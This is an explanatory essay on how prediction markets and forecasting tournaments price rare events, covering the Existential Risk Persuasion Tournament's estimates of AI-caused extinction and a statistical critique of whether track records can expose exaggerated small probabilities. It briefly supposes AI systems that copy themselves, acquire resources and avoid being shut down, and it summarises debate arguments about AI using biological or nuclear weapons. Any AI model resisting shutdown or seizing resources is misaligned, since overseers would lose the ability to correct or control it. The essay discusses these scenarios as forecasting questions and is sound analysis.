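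An "event" here is a heading under which Polymarket lists related contracts. A presidential election is one event, with a separate contract for each candidate. Suppose buyers lose 20% on each of the 20 contracts in one event, and gain 10% on each of ten other events that have one contract each. The average over the 30 contracts is a loss of 10%. The average over the eleven events is a gain of 7%, because the big event counts once instead of 20 times. If buyers spent $900 on the big event and $10 on each of the others, they lost 17% overall.

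The results on Polymarket were similar. Events with many contracts tended to have lower returns, so giving every event equal weight raised the average return by 10.3 percentage points. Buyers also spent the most on events with poor returns, so weighting events by spending lowered the average by 23.4 points.

The gain per event is weak evidence that cheap contracts are underpriced. Four-fifths of the events had only one contract, and buyers of those contracts lost 2.3%. The positive average comes from events with more than one contract, especially those with two to five, where the average return was 47%. A few unlikely wins can produce an average that high, since a one-cent contract that wins returns 9,900%.

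In the middle row, buyers lost money on the average contract even though contracts won slightly more often than their prices implied. This can happen because the return is the error divided by the price. If one-cent contracts never win, their error is −1 point and their return is −100%. If nine-cent contracts win 11% of the time, their error is +2 points and their return is +22%. With equal numbers of each, the average error is +0.5 points and the average return is −39%.

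The first row is the easiest to interpret as a probability. The average unit cost 1.17 cents and paid out about 0.94% of the time, with a confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.3%. On average, these prices were therefore off by less than a factor of two. But the average combines the cheapest contracts with nine-cent ones, and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Excluding the lowest prices makes the bias clearer. Between two and ten cents, buyers lost 4.1% per contract and 23.8% per dollar, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. Below five cents, the loss per contract was 0.5%, which Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could not distinguish from zero. As on Kalshi, takers did worse than makers. On purchases below ten cents, takers lost 31.2% per contract and makers lost 3.5%.

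### Politics, sports and the weather

The Polymarket averages combine subjects with very different returns. In politics, buyers of contracts priced below ten cents lost 16% per contract and 46% per dollar. In cryptocurrency markets, they lost 15% per contract and 13% per dollar. In sports, the category with the most contracts, they gained 2% per contract and 18% per dollar, although the per-dollar figure has a confidence interval from −75% to +111%.

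*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured such differences on both exchanges using 353 million trades. It models the log-odds of the event as a constant plus a slope times the log-odds of the price. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, as in the favorite-longshot bias, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The slope was 1.83 for Kalshi political contracts between two days and a month from resolution, and 0.69 for weather contracts in their last hour. Using the slopes alone, a ten-cent political contract would win about 1.8% of the time and a ten-cent weather contract about 18%. These figures are only illustrative, because they ignore the constant and prices in the middle of the scale largely determine the slope. Still, a correction that improves political prices could make weather prices worse.

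The pricing error can also change within a single subject, as it does in Polymarket's daily temperature contracts. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found that low-priced contracts were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points 48 hours before the day's peak temperature, and that this error faded as the peak approached. The larger error was in contracts priced at 75 to 95 cents, which were overpriced by about ten points six hours before the peak, whereas favorites are usually underpriced. Betting against the low-priced contracts one to two days ahead won 97.8% of the time in July 2026 but lost 0.13% before fees, because the rare losses slightly outweighed the many small gains.

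Parlays, single bets that several things will all happen, carry a further markup. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that Kalshi's sports parlays cost more than the product of their parts' prices, even when the separate prices were almost perfectly calibrated. Three independent events at 20% each have only a 0.8% chance of all happening, so a parlay can be one of the few ways to trade on a probability below 1%, but the markup makes its price too high even when its parts are priced accurately.

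### Why a price can differ from what traders believe

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. The "no" side traded at around 96 cents for months, which implies a 4% chance of his return if the price is read as a probability. But a trader who gave it no chance would have earned only 4.2% by buying "no" and locking up the money for most of a year, when a savings account might have paid nearly as much.

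Gebele and Matthes therefore treat a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for the delay before payment. Near-certain contracts tend to trade at lower prices the further they are from settlement, and adjusting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that pattern. The distortion grows with the delay. At 4% interest a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 68 cents today. If an exchange paid no interest on open positions, "yes" on a ten-year contract could trade at about 32 cents even if every buyer of "no" thought the event impossible.

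The cost of tying up money until a contract settles pushes low prices up, because a bet against a five-cent event ties up 95 cents and a bet on it ties up only five. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reports that earlier research on the exchange Intrade found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points in long-dated contracts. In Maresca's own simulation, which used language models as traders, a two-year wait had an effect of only 0.72 points, though such traders may behave more rationally than people do. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024 and Polymarket in 2025, which should shrink the distortion.

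Interest lost while waiting for contracts to settle can't explain much of the bias on Kalshi, however. Bürgi and colleagues used prices from the last ten days of trading. Over ten days, 4% annual interest on a dollar comes to about a tenth of a cent, while the shortfall on a five-cent contract was about 1.6 cents. Polymarket lets sellers in some events back several contracts with the same money. This should make it cheaper to bet against longshots, but losses on cheap contracts were no smaller there.

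A taste for long odds might explain more. Some people may pay five cents for what they know is a 3% chance because they enjoy the prospect of a twentyfold payout, as with a lottery ticket. The price would then be higher than anyone's estimate of the probability. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for such people by ranking accounts on their past purchases. The tenth of accounts with the strongest taste for longshots made 27% of the next month's cheap purchases, so the habit persists. But they lost 22.0% on those purchases, only slightly more than the 20.3% everyone else lost, so even if lottery-style buyers set the prices, other people pay them too.

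Mistaken beliefs don't fully explain the Polymarket data either. A general tendency to exaggerate small chances should appear in sports and be strongest at the extremes, but the largest errors at low prices were around 35 cents. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026), which analyzes 41.6 million Kalshi trades, reports that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no", perhaps because they prefer betting that something will happen.

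Prices of cheap contracts are also imprecise. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) reports a gap of 13% to 18% between the best offers to buy and to sell in the least likely tenth of Polymarket contracts. It attributes the gap mainly to the risk for traders who post these offers, since they can gain little and lose a lot.

Even without these frictions, a price can differ from traders' average belief. In a 2006 model by the economist Charles Manski, which Bürgi and colleagues summarize, traders stake all their money on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of *p*, their average belief could then be anywhere from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*², or 0.25% to 9.75% at five cents. Later models narrow this range to a single value, but only if traders bet more cautiously and their beliefs are spread symmetrically.

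### What a price of 1 to 10 cents supports

Someone who only wants a forecast can ignore the question of belief and correct the price using the past win rates of similar contracts. For a five-cent contract, the average Polymarket loss per contract gives a probability of about 4.7%, and the loss for politics alone gives 4.2%. Kalshi's fitted line gives 3.4%, and the loss per dollar in Polymarket's political markets gives 2.7%. These figures are rough because most apply the average for a whole price band to a single price. They suggest that a five-cent political contract close to its deadline usually has about a 3% or 4% chance of paying out. Outside sports and weather, it is fairly well established that such contracts are overpriced. The size of the correction could easily be wrong by half, but none of the studies supports dividing such prices by ten.

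The error also runs in the opposite direction from that of the Good Judgment Project's ordinary volunteers, who gave 5% to outcomes that happened 10% of the time. So people don't consistently overstate or understate small probabilities. The direction of the error depends on how they are asked and whether they have to bet money on their answer.

### Below one cent, and markets on human extinction

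Kalshi trades only in whole cents, so its lowest price is one cent, whether an event has a 1% chance or a 0.001% chance. Le excludes all prices below five cents. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe include the cheapest purchases, but their chart of accuracy by price groups everything under one cent together, and returns in that group vary widely. Sampling error alone would make a finer breakdown hard to interpret. Frictions also become as large as the probability being measured. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a dollar is worth a tenth of a cent, about what the other side gives up in interest by waiting ten days. These data therefore can't show whether markets distinguish 0.5% from 0.05%.

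Human extinction is an even harder case, because nobody would be alive to collect the payout. Someone who thinks it has a 20% chance of happening by 2040 has no financial reason to pay even one cent for a contract on it. Those who bet against it can't lose, but they have to wait until 2040 for their money. The play-money site Manifold has many markets of this kind on AI, and the LessWrong user scrooge mcduck observes that they "trade more like opinion polls".

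The forum post *futarchy xrisks and near misses* argues that people's irrationality about catastrophic risks, which markets do little to correct, is a bigger obstacle than payment. Some catastrophes would leave survivors or take years to unfold, and the economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges, which would be valuable to people who expected a disaster. The arithmetic supports the concern about irrationality. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, someone who pays one cent a year for a contract that pays $1 if it happens loses an average of nine-tenths of a cent a year, which is unlikely to change their mind. Someone who sells the same contract for a hundredth of a cent is underpricing it tenfold, but would on average go a thousand years before having to pay.

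## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its AI forecasts

A prediction market can't reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, and a tournament that scores forecasts against events has to wait until 2100 to score forecasts for that year. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and few short-term events are good proxies for the long-term outcome. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute, which applies the science of forecasting to policy questions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to avoid this delay. The tournament produced the first public forecasts of AI-caused extinction that superforecasters had a financial incentive to get right.

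### How the tournament worked

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts worked on 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some questions covered the next two years and others ran to 2030, 2050 or 2100. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments. Prizes went to people whose written arguments helped others forecast better.

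The experts were an unusual sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long prioritized preventing extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspects that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, and so to high estimates of the risk.

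### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check yet

For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own probability and also guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the closest guesses earned the highest scores. The idea is that people have to think hard about the question itself to predict what other careful people will conclude.

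Scoring participants on how well they predict others' answers works only if those answers tend to be close to the truth. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, but superforecasters will predictably say 0.4%. Someone with excellent evidence for 5% still gets the best score by guessing that superforecasters will say 0.4%. The score doesn't penalize a bias that everyone shares or reward anyone for avoiding it.

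The method also assumes that people who predict others' answers well are better at predicting the distant future. Hadshar and the institute's researchers report evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but say it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones. The superforecasters may have scored higher because they know how their colleagues think, since they are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts. They predicted the experts' answers about as well as the experts did, and their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters.

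How far to trust reciprocal scores matters a lot, because people with high scores gave lower estimates of the danger. The top fifth of superforecasters, 16 people, had a median of 0.088% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, five people, had a median of 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts. Anyone who trusted the scores completely would therefore rely on those five people and cut the experts' estimate more than tenfold.

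Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. People often assume that others share their opinions. If so, anyone with an unusual opinion will tend to get a poor reciprocal score, whether the opinion is right or wrong.

### The forecasts

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median probabilities that AI would cause each by a given date:

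| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' extinction estimate for 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', a gap that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use to argue against basing policy on such numbers. The ratio is larger for nearer dates: about 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. The groups differ less about how likely an AI catastrophe would be to lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median extinction estimate by its median catastrophe estimate suggests a chance of about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts.

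The medians also depend on who is in the sample. After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters answered another survey. The median of their original forecasts was 0.225%, so leaving out about ten people lowered the headline figure by two-fifths. The confidence intervals for the medians were fairly narrow, with upper limits two to five times the lower ones for total extinction risk. But these intervals measure only the uncertainty about each group's median, not how much individuals disagreed or how far the group might be from the truth.

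Participants who gave high probabilities for AI risks also tended to give high probabilities for nuclear and biological risks. Their AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

Despite the gap, the two groups gave similar answers about what to do. The institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave the largest share to AI. When it asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. For a small additional budget, then, it made little difference whether the probability was 0.38% or 3%.

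### Why debate didn't close the gap

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's view in four months of discussion, although participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence perfectly rationally. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely when events would not soon prove them wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. This pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger is decades away.

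The format may be partly to blame. One participant recalled working with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details of the question had faded from memory. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate and wanted to set up calls.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested that explanation in a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were very concerned about it. They read, wrote and talked on video calls over eight weeks, with the median skeptic spending 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, was 0.10%, and the concerned group's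 was 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public were starting to take notice of AI, not because of the debate.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Averaged over the possible answers, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

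The average is small partly because the skeptics thought a positive finding was unlikely. In an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains that the skeptics gave it a chance of about 1%, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. They generally distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated.

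The two groups' long-run forecasts were much closer. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. Much of their disagreement about the risk by 2100 is therefore about timing.

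### The 38 questions scored in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare those forecasts with outcomes. Four of the questions were about AI. Three of these concerned scores on standard tests: MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. The fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

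| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

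Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

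The institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would always put extinction risk at zero, so its success is weak evidence about whether 0.38% is a sensible estimate.

The Olympiad result doesn't by itself show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. Among events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 should happen. Similarly, a forecaster who gave each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming Pope was perfectly calibrated, even though the winner got only 1%. To judge the superforecasters' calibration, one would need to know how many other kinds of AI progress they gave about 2.3%, and how many of those failed to occur, which a table of events that did happen can't show.

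The same problem affects the comparison with experts. Someone who expects rapid change everywhere will look accurate in a table of rapid changes. This may partly explain the experts' apparent advantage, because on the green technology questions the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters and were further from the truth.

The four AI results also overlap heavily. All of them reflect the rapid improvement of language models after 2022, so someone who underestimated that trend would probably forecast all four poorly. If the results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the results would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. If they amount to a single observation of average strength, the factor is a little under three. The right factor is probably nearer to three, which is a modest reason to trust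 the AI experts more about AI progress.

The institute also checked whether people who did better on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the low estimates can't be defended on the grounds that the most accurate participants were the least worried. Skill may still matter, because luck has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions, which pushes measured correlations toward zero. The results therefore don't yet show whose estimate for 2100 deserves more weight. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including one about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and the experts at 9%.

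### Later forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts made since the tournament have also mostly underestimated AI progress, which suggests that the tournament's forecasters weren't just unlucky in their timing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

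Several of these predictions come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its experts were underestimating progress again. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) adds a forecast about the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems.

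| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
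| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026, before the survey closed |
| AI solving a Millennium Problem | 5% chance in 2026 (top human and AI forecasters) | OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

These results are better evidence than the tournament's four because they cover revenue as well as test scores, and many of the forecasters had already seen AI beat earlier predictions. But the five results aren't independent. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of his own forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who hedged this way would have underestimated progress on nearly every measure.

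Not all AI forecasts err in this direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, found that participants underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Alexander reports that some experts don't think the repeated underestimates show a real failure of forecasting.

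Forecasts of AI test scores, though, have been too slow often enough that the next one will probably be too slow as well. The panel has begun to adjust. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. Assuming human-level AI arrives this century, superforecasters now expect it slightly sooner than experts do, with median dates of 2047 and 2050 respectively.

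### Whether faster progress means a higher risk

The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on when very capable AI arrives and on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe once it exists. The forecasters' errors so far concern its arrival, since they expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did. Those errors don't necessarily mean that their forecasts of catastrophe are too low.

The tournament's follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how much the arrival date matters. When participants supposed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' answers imply that becoming certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their estimate four or five times, which would still leave it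 well below the experts'. Similarly, the skeptics in the later debate already gave a 90% chance to extremely capable AI by 2100, but put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.1%.

The skeptics' estimates were low mostly because of what they expected to happen afterward. Teams that argued for low numbers said that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Teams that argued for high numbers answered that AI could use biological or nuclear weapons, or improve itself until it found some other method, and might need to succeed only once. An AI's gold-medal performance in mathematics doesn't resolve these disagreements.

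The superforecasters' record of underestimating AI progress undermines their forecasts for 2030 and 2050 most, because faster progress should matter more for earlier dates. Their median for extinction by 2050 was 0.03%, about a thirteenth of their figure for 2100. If everything they expected by 2100 happened by 2050, their 2050 forecast would have to rise about thirteenfold, while their 2100 forecast might hardly change. Earlier AI would also give society less time to prepare, which could raise the risk at every date.

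The skeptics said most progress in AI's abilities would hardly affect their risk estimates, but a convincing demonstration of self-copying and resistance to shutdown would raise them tenfold. A forecast conditional on a specific dangerous ability, as in the institute's later study of epidemics, therefore addresses the link between capability and harm more directly than a test score does.

Skill at forecasting technology may not extend to forecasting society's response, either, and estimating the risk of catastrophe requires both. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares the claims in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known early scenario of AI development, with later events. The scenario's technical predictions were mostly right, but its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture were mostly wrong.

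Recent expert estimates of AI risk are not obviously higher than the tournament's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts see a 0.3% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave estimates of 0.35% and 5%. The forecasters are different and the definitions may be too, so the lower figures don't mean that experts have become less worried. But they provide no evidence that four years of unexpectedly fast progress have raised experts' estimates.

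### Percentages, odds and very small numbers

The way the institute asked the question may have affected the answers more than any of this. When it surveyed the public, it asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The odds version produced estimates about a million times lower, a difference that would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

People who see a percentage scale may treat 1% as the smallest normal answer, while odds bring to mind lotteries and lightning strikes. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about whether the format or the accompanying examples of very unlikely events had the larger effect. Either way, most of the public probably had no particular number in mind. They may have meant only "very unlikely", and the form of the question turned that into a figure.

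An institute employee replied that the effect was probably weaker in the tournament, because most experts had already thought about their estimates and superforecasters were more used to working with probabilities. A commenter pointed out that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, so the gap between the groups would nearly disappear.

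The superforecasters' other answers make an effect that large seem unlikely. They gave a 0.0001% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 and a 0.0043% chance of extinction from natural causes other than disease by 2100, so the percentage format didn't stop them from writing very small numbers. The format could still have shifted the 0.38% figure severalfold. Measuring the shift would require an experiment that tested both formats on superforecasters and experts.

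Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low. The institute had listed better methods for such forecasts among its plans in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, and in 2025 it still described them as future work. The columnist Tim Harford is more critical of such figures, and in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) he likens stating a probability of doom to making up a number. That is a fair description of the public's answers, which changed a millionfold depending on the format, but it is less fair to people who spent months on the question and gave different answers for different dates and dangers.

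In the institute's newest approach, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading AI models research and forecast catastrophic risks every week. They also make conditional forecasts of how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Because models don't tire, researchers could ask them the same question in dozens of formats to see how much the answers vary, which would measure consistency but not accuracy. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions but have underestimated AI progress, as people have. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

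## Whether a track record can reveal errors about rare events

Nobody can yet score the tournament's forecasts of AI-caused extinction against outcomes. Anyone who prefers the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, or the reverse, has to rely on how the forecasters did on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that relying on other questions can't work and that governments should not act on such numbers. As part of their argument, they calculate that it would take at least hundreds of millions of forecasts to detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks, but the number is that large mostly because they assume the forecasters answer different questions.

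### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think people should ask for the evidence behind forecasts of AI extinction, just as everyone would if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They consider what evidence a forecaster could offer.

Forecasters can base an estimate on how often similar events have happened. Car insurers do this with past accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents as comparisons for human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

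Even a long record of similar but smaller events may not show how likely an extreme one is. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a regular curve, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But if the curve bends down slightly beyond the data, the chance could be a thousand times smaller.

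A forecaster could also use a theory to estimate how likely a rare event is. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it.

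Without comparable events or a theory, a forecast is a personal judgment, and the forecaster's record is the only reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records are valuable in geopolitics. They object to relying on them for extinction forecasts because the forecaster's past questions were too different, the event is too rare, and the result would come too late. For example, a good record on elections wouldn't make someone's prediction of an alien landing credible.

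Their last premise is that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that restricts the open release of AI models owes the people and companies who would have benefited an explanation based on more than a guess. They don't object to AI risk forecasts as academic work, and think private decision-makers may find them helpful.

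### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

To show that track records can't reveal exaggerated risks, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does too, but never reports less than 1%, even if the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

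People can easily end up like G. titotal imagines asking someone who knows little about volcanoes how likely a huge eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. To avoid sounding overconfident, this person says 5%, about 700 times the scientific estimate of 0.007%.

F is the better forecaster, but only a very long record would show it. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better average log score, or a trillion for a better average Brier score. They conclude that if someone systematically overestimates tail risks, "it is simply empirically undetectable".

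The answer depends on F's average advantage and on how much luck affects the scores. G's minimum forecast, *ε*, is 0.01. F and G differ only when the true probability is below *ε*, which happens on 1% of questions. On those questions, F's average advantage is about *ε*/4 by log score and *ε*²/3 by Brier score. Averaged over all questions, its advantage is therefore about *ε*²/4, or 0.000025, by log score and *ε*³/3, or 0.00000033, by Brier score.

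Luck matters so much because Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast two different sets of events. Even a perfect forecaster scores far worse on coin flips than on events with a 1% chance. If F gets slightly more questions near even odds, F will score worse than G for reasons unrelated to skill. Each must answer about 2.7 × *v* / (average advantage)² questions, where *v* is the variance of the difference between F's score on one question and G's on another. Narayanan and Kapoor put *v* at about 0.1. Because the advantage is proportional to *ε*² or *ε*³, the number of questions grows as 1/*ε*⁴ or 1/*ε*⁶, which gives their estimates of a hundred million and a trillion. These are only orders of magnitude, and exact constants give about two billion and two trillion.

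But an evaluator can give F and G the same questions. Their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, so 99% of the questions add no noise to the comparison. By log score, the variance of the difference between their scores falls from about 0.5 to 0.000025, and the number of questions needed falls to about 108,000. The evaluator can also score only the questions on which F and G disagree, which are the ones with true probabilities below 1%.

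| Questions | Number needed, log score | Number needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, true probabilities from 0 to 100% | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same for both, true probabilities from 0 to 100% | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same for both, true probabilities from 0 to 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

These figures assume that the average difference in scores is normally distributed, which is a rough approximation in the last row because only about five events would happen among 1,100 questions. Still, using the same questions and keeping only the informative ones reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of about two million for the log score and two billion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's setup is realistic for websites where people choose their own questions, but it doesn't establish a general limit on what a track record can show.

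### Counting events that don't happen

A simpler test is to count events instead of scoring forecasts. Suppose 300 independent events are each given a 1% chance and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, this result would have only about a 5% chance, which is low enough to reject them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine a forecaster A who gives AI extinction a 1% chance and a forecaster B who gives it a one-in-a-million chance. Suppose A and B give these same probabilities to each of 300 independent events that will resolve soon. If A is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one event happens, which B considered only 0.03% likely. If B is right, almost certainly none happens, which A considered only 5% likely. Either way, the results will probably discredit one of them.

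It would take even fewer questions to test whether the superforecasters or the AI experts were more accurate. If the experts gave a 3% chance to each of 100 independent events and the superforecasters gave 0.38%, the chance that none would happen is 5% if the experts were right and 68% if the superforecasters were right.

The number of non-events needed to refute forecasts of a given probability is about three divided by that probability, or about 30,000 for forecasts of 1 in 10,000 each and three million for forecasts of one in a million each. A track record could therefore show that someone's 1% forecasts are far too high, but it is unlikely ever to show this for 1-in-10,000 forecasts. Small errors are hard to detect even near 1%. If the true probability is 0.5%, a forecaster who says 0.5% needs about 2,700 shared questions to have a 95% chance of getting a better log score than one who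 says 1%.

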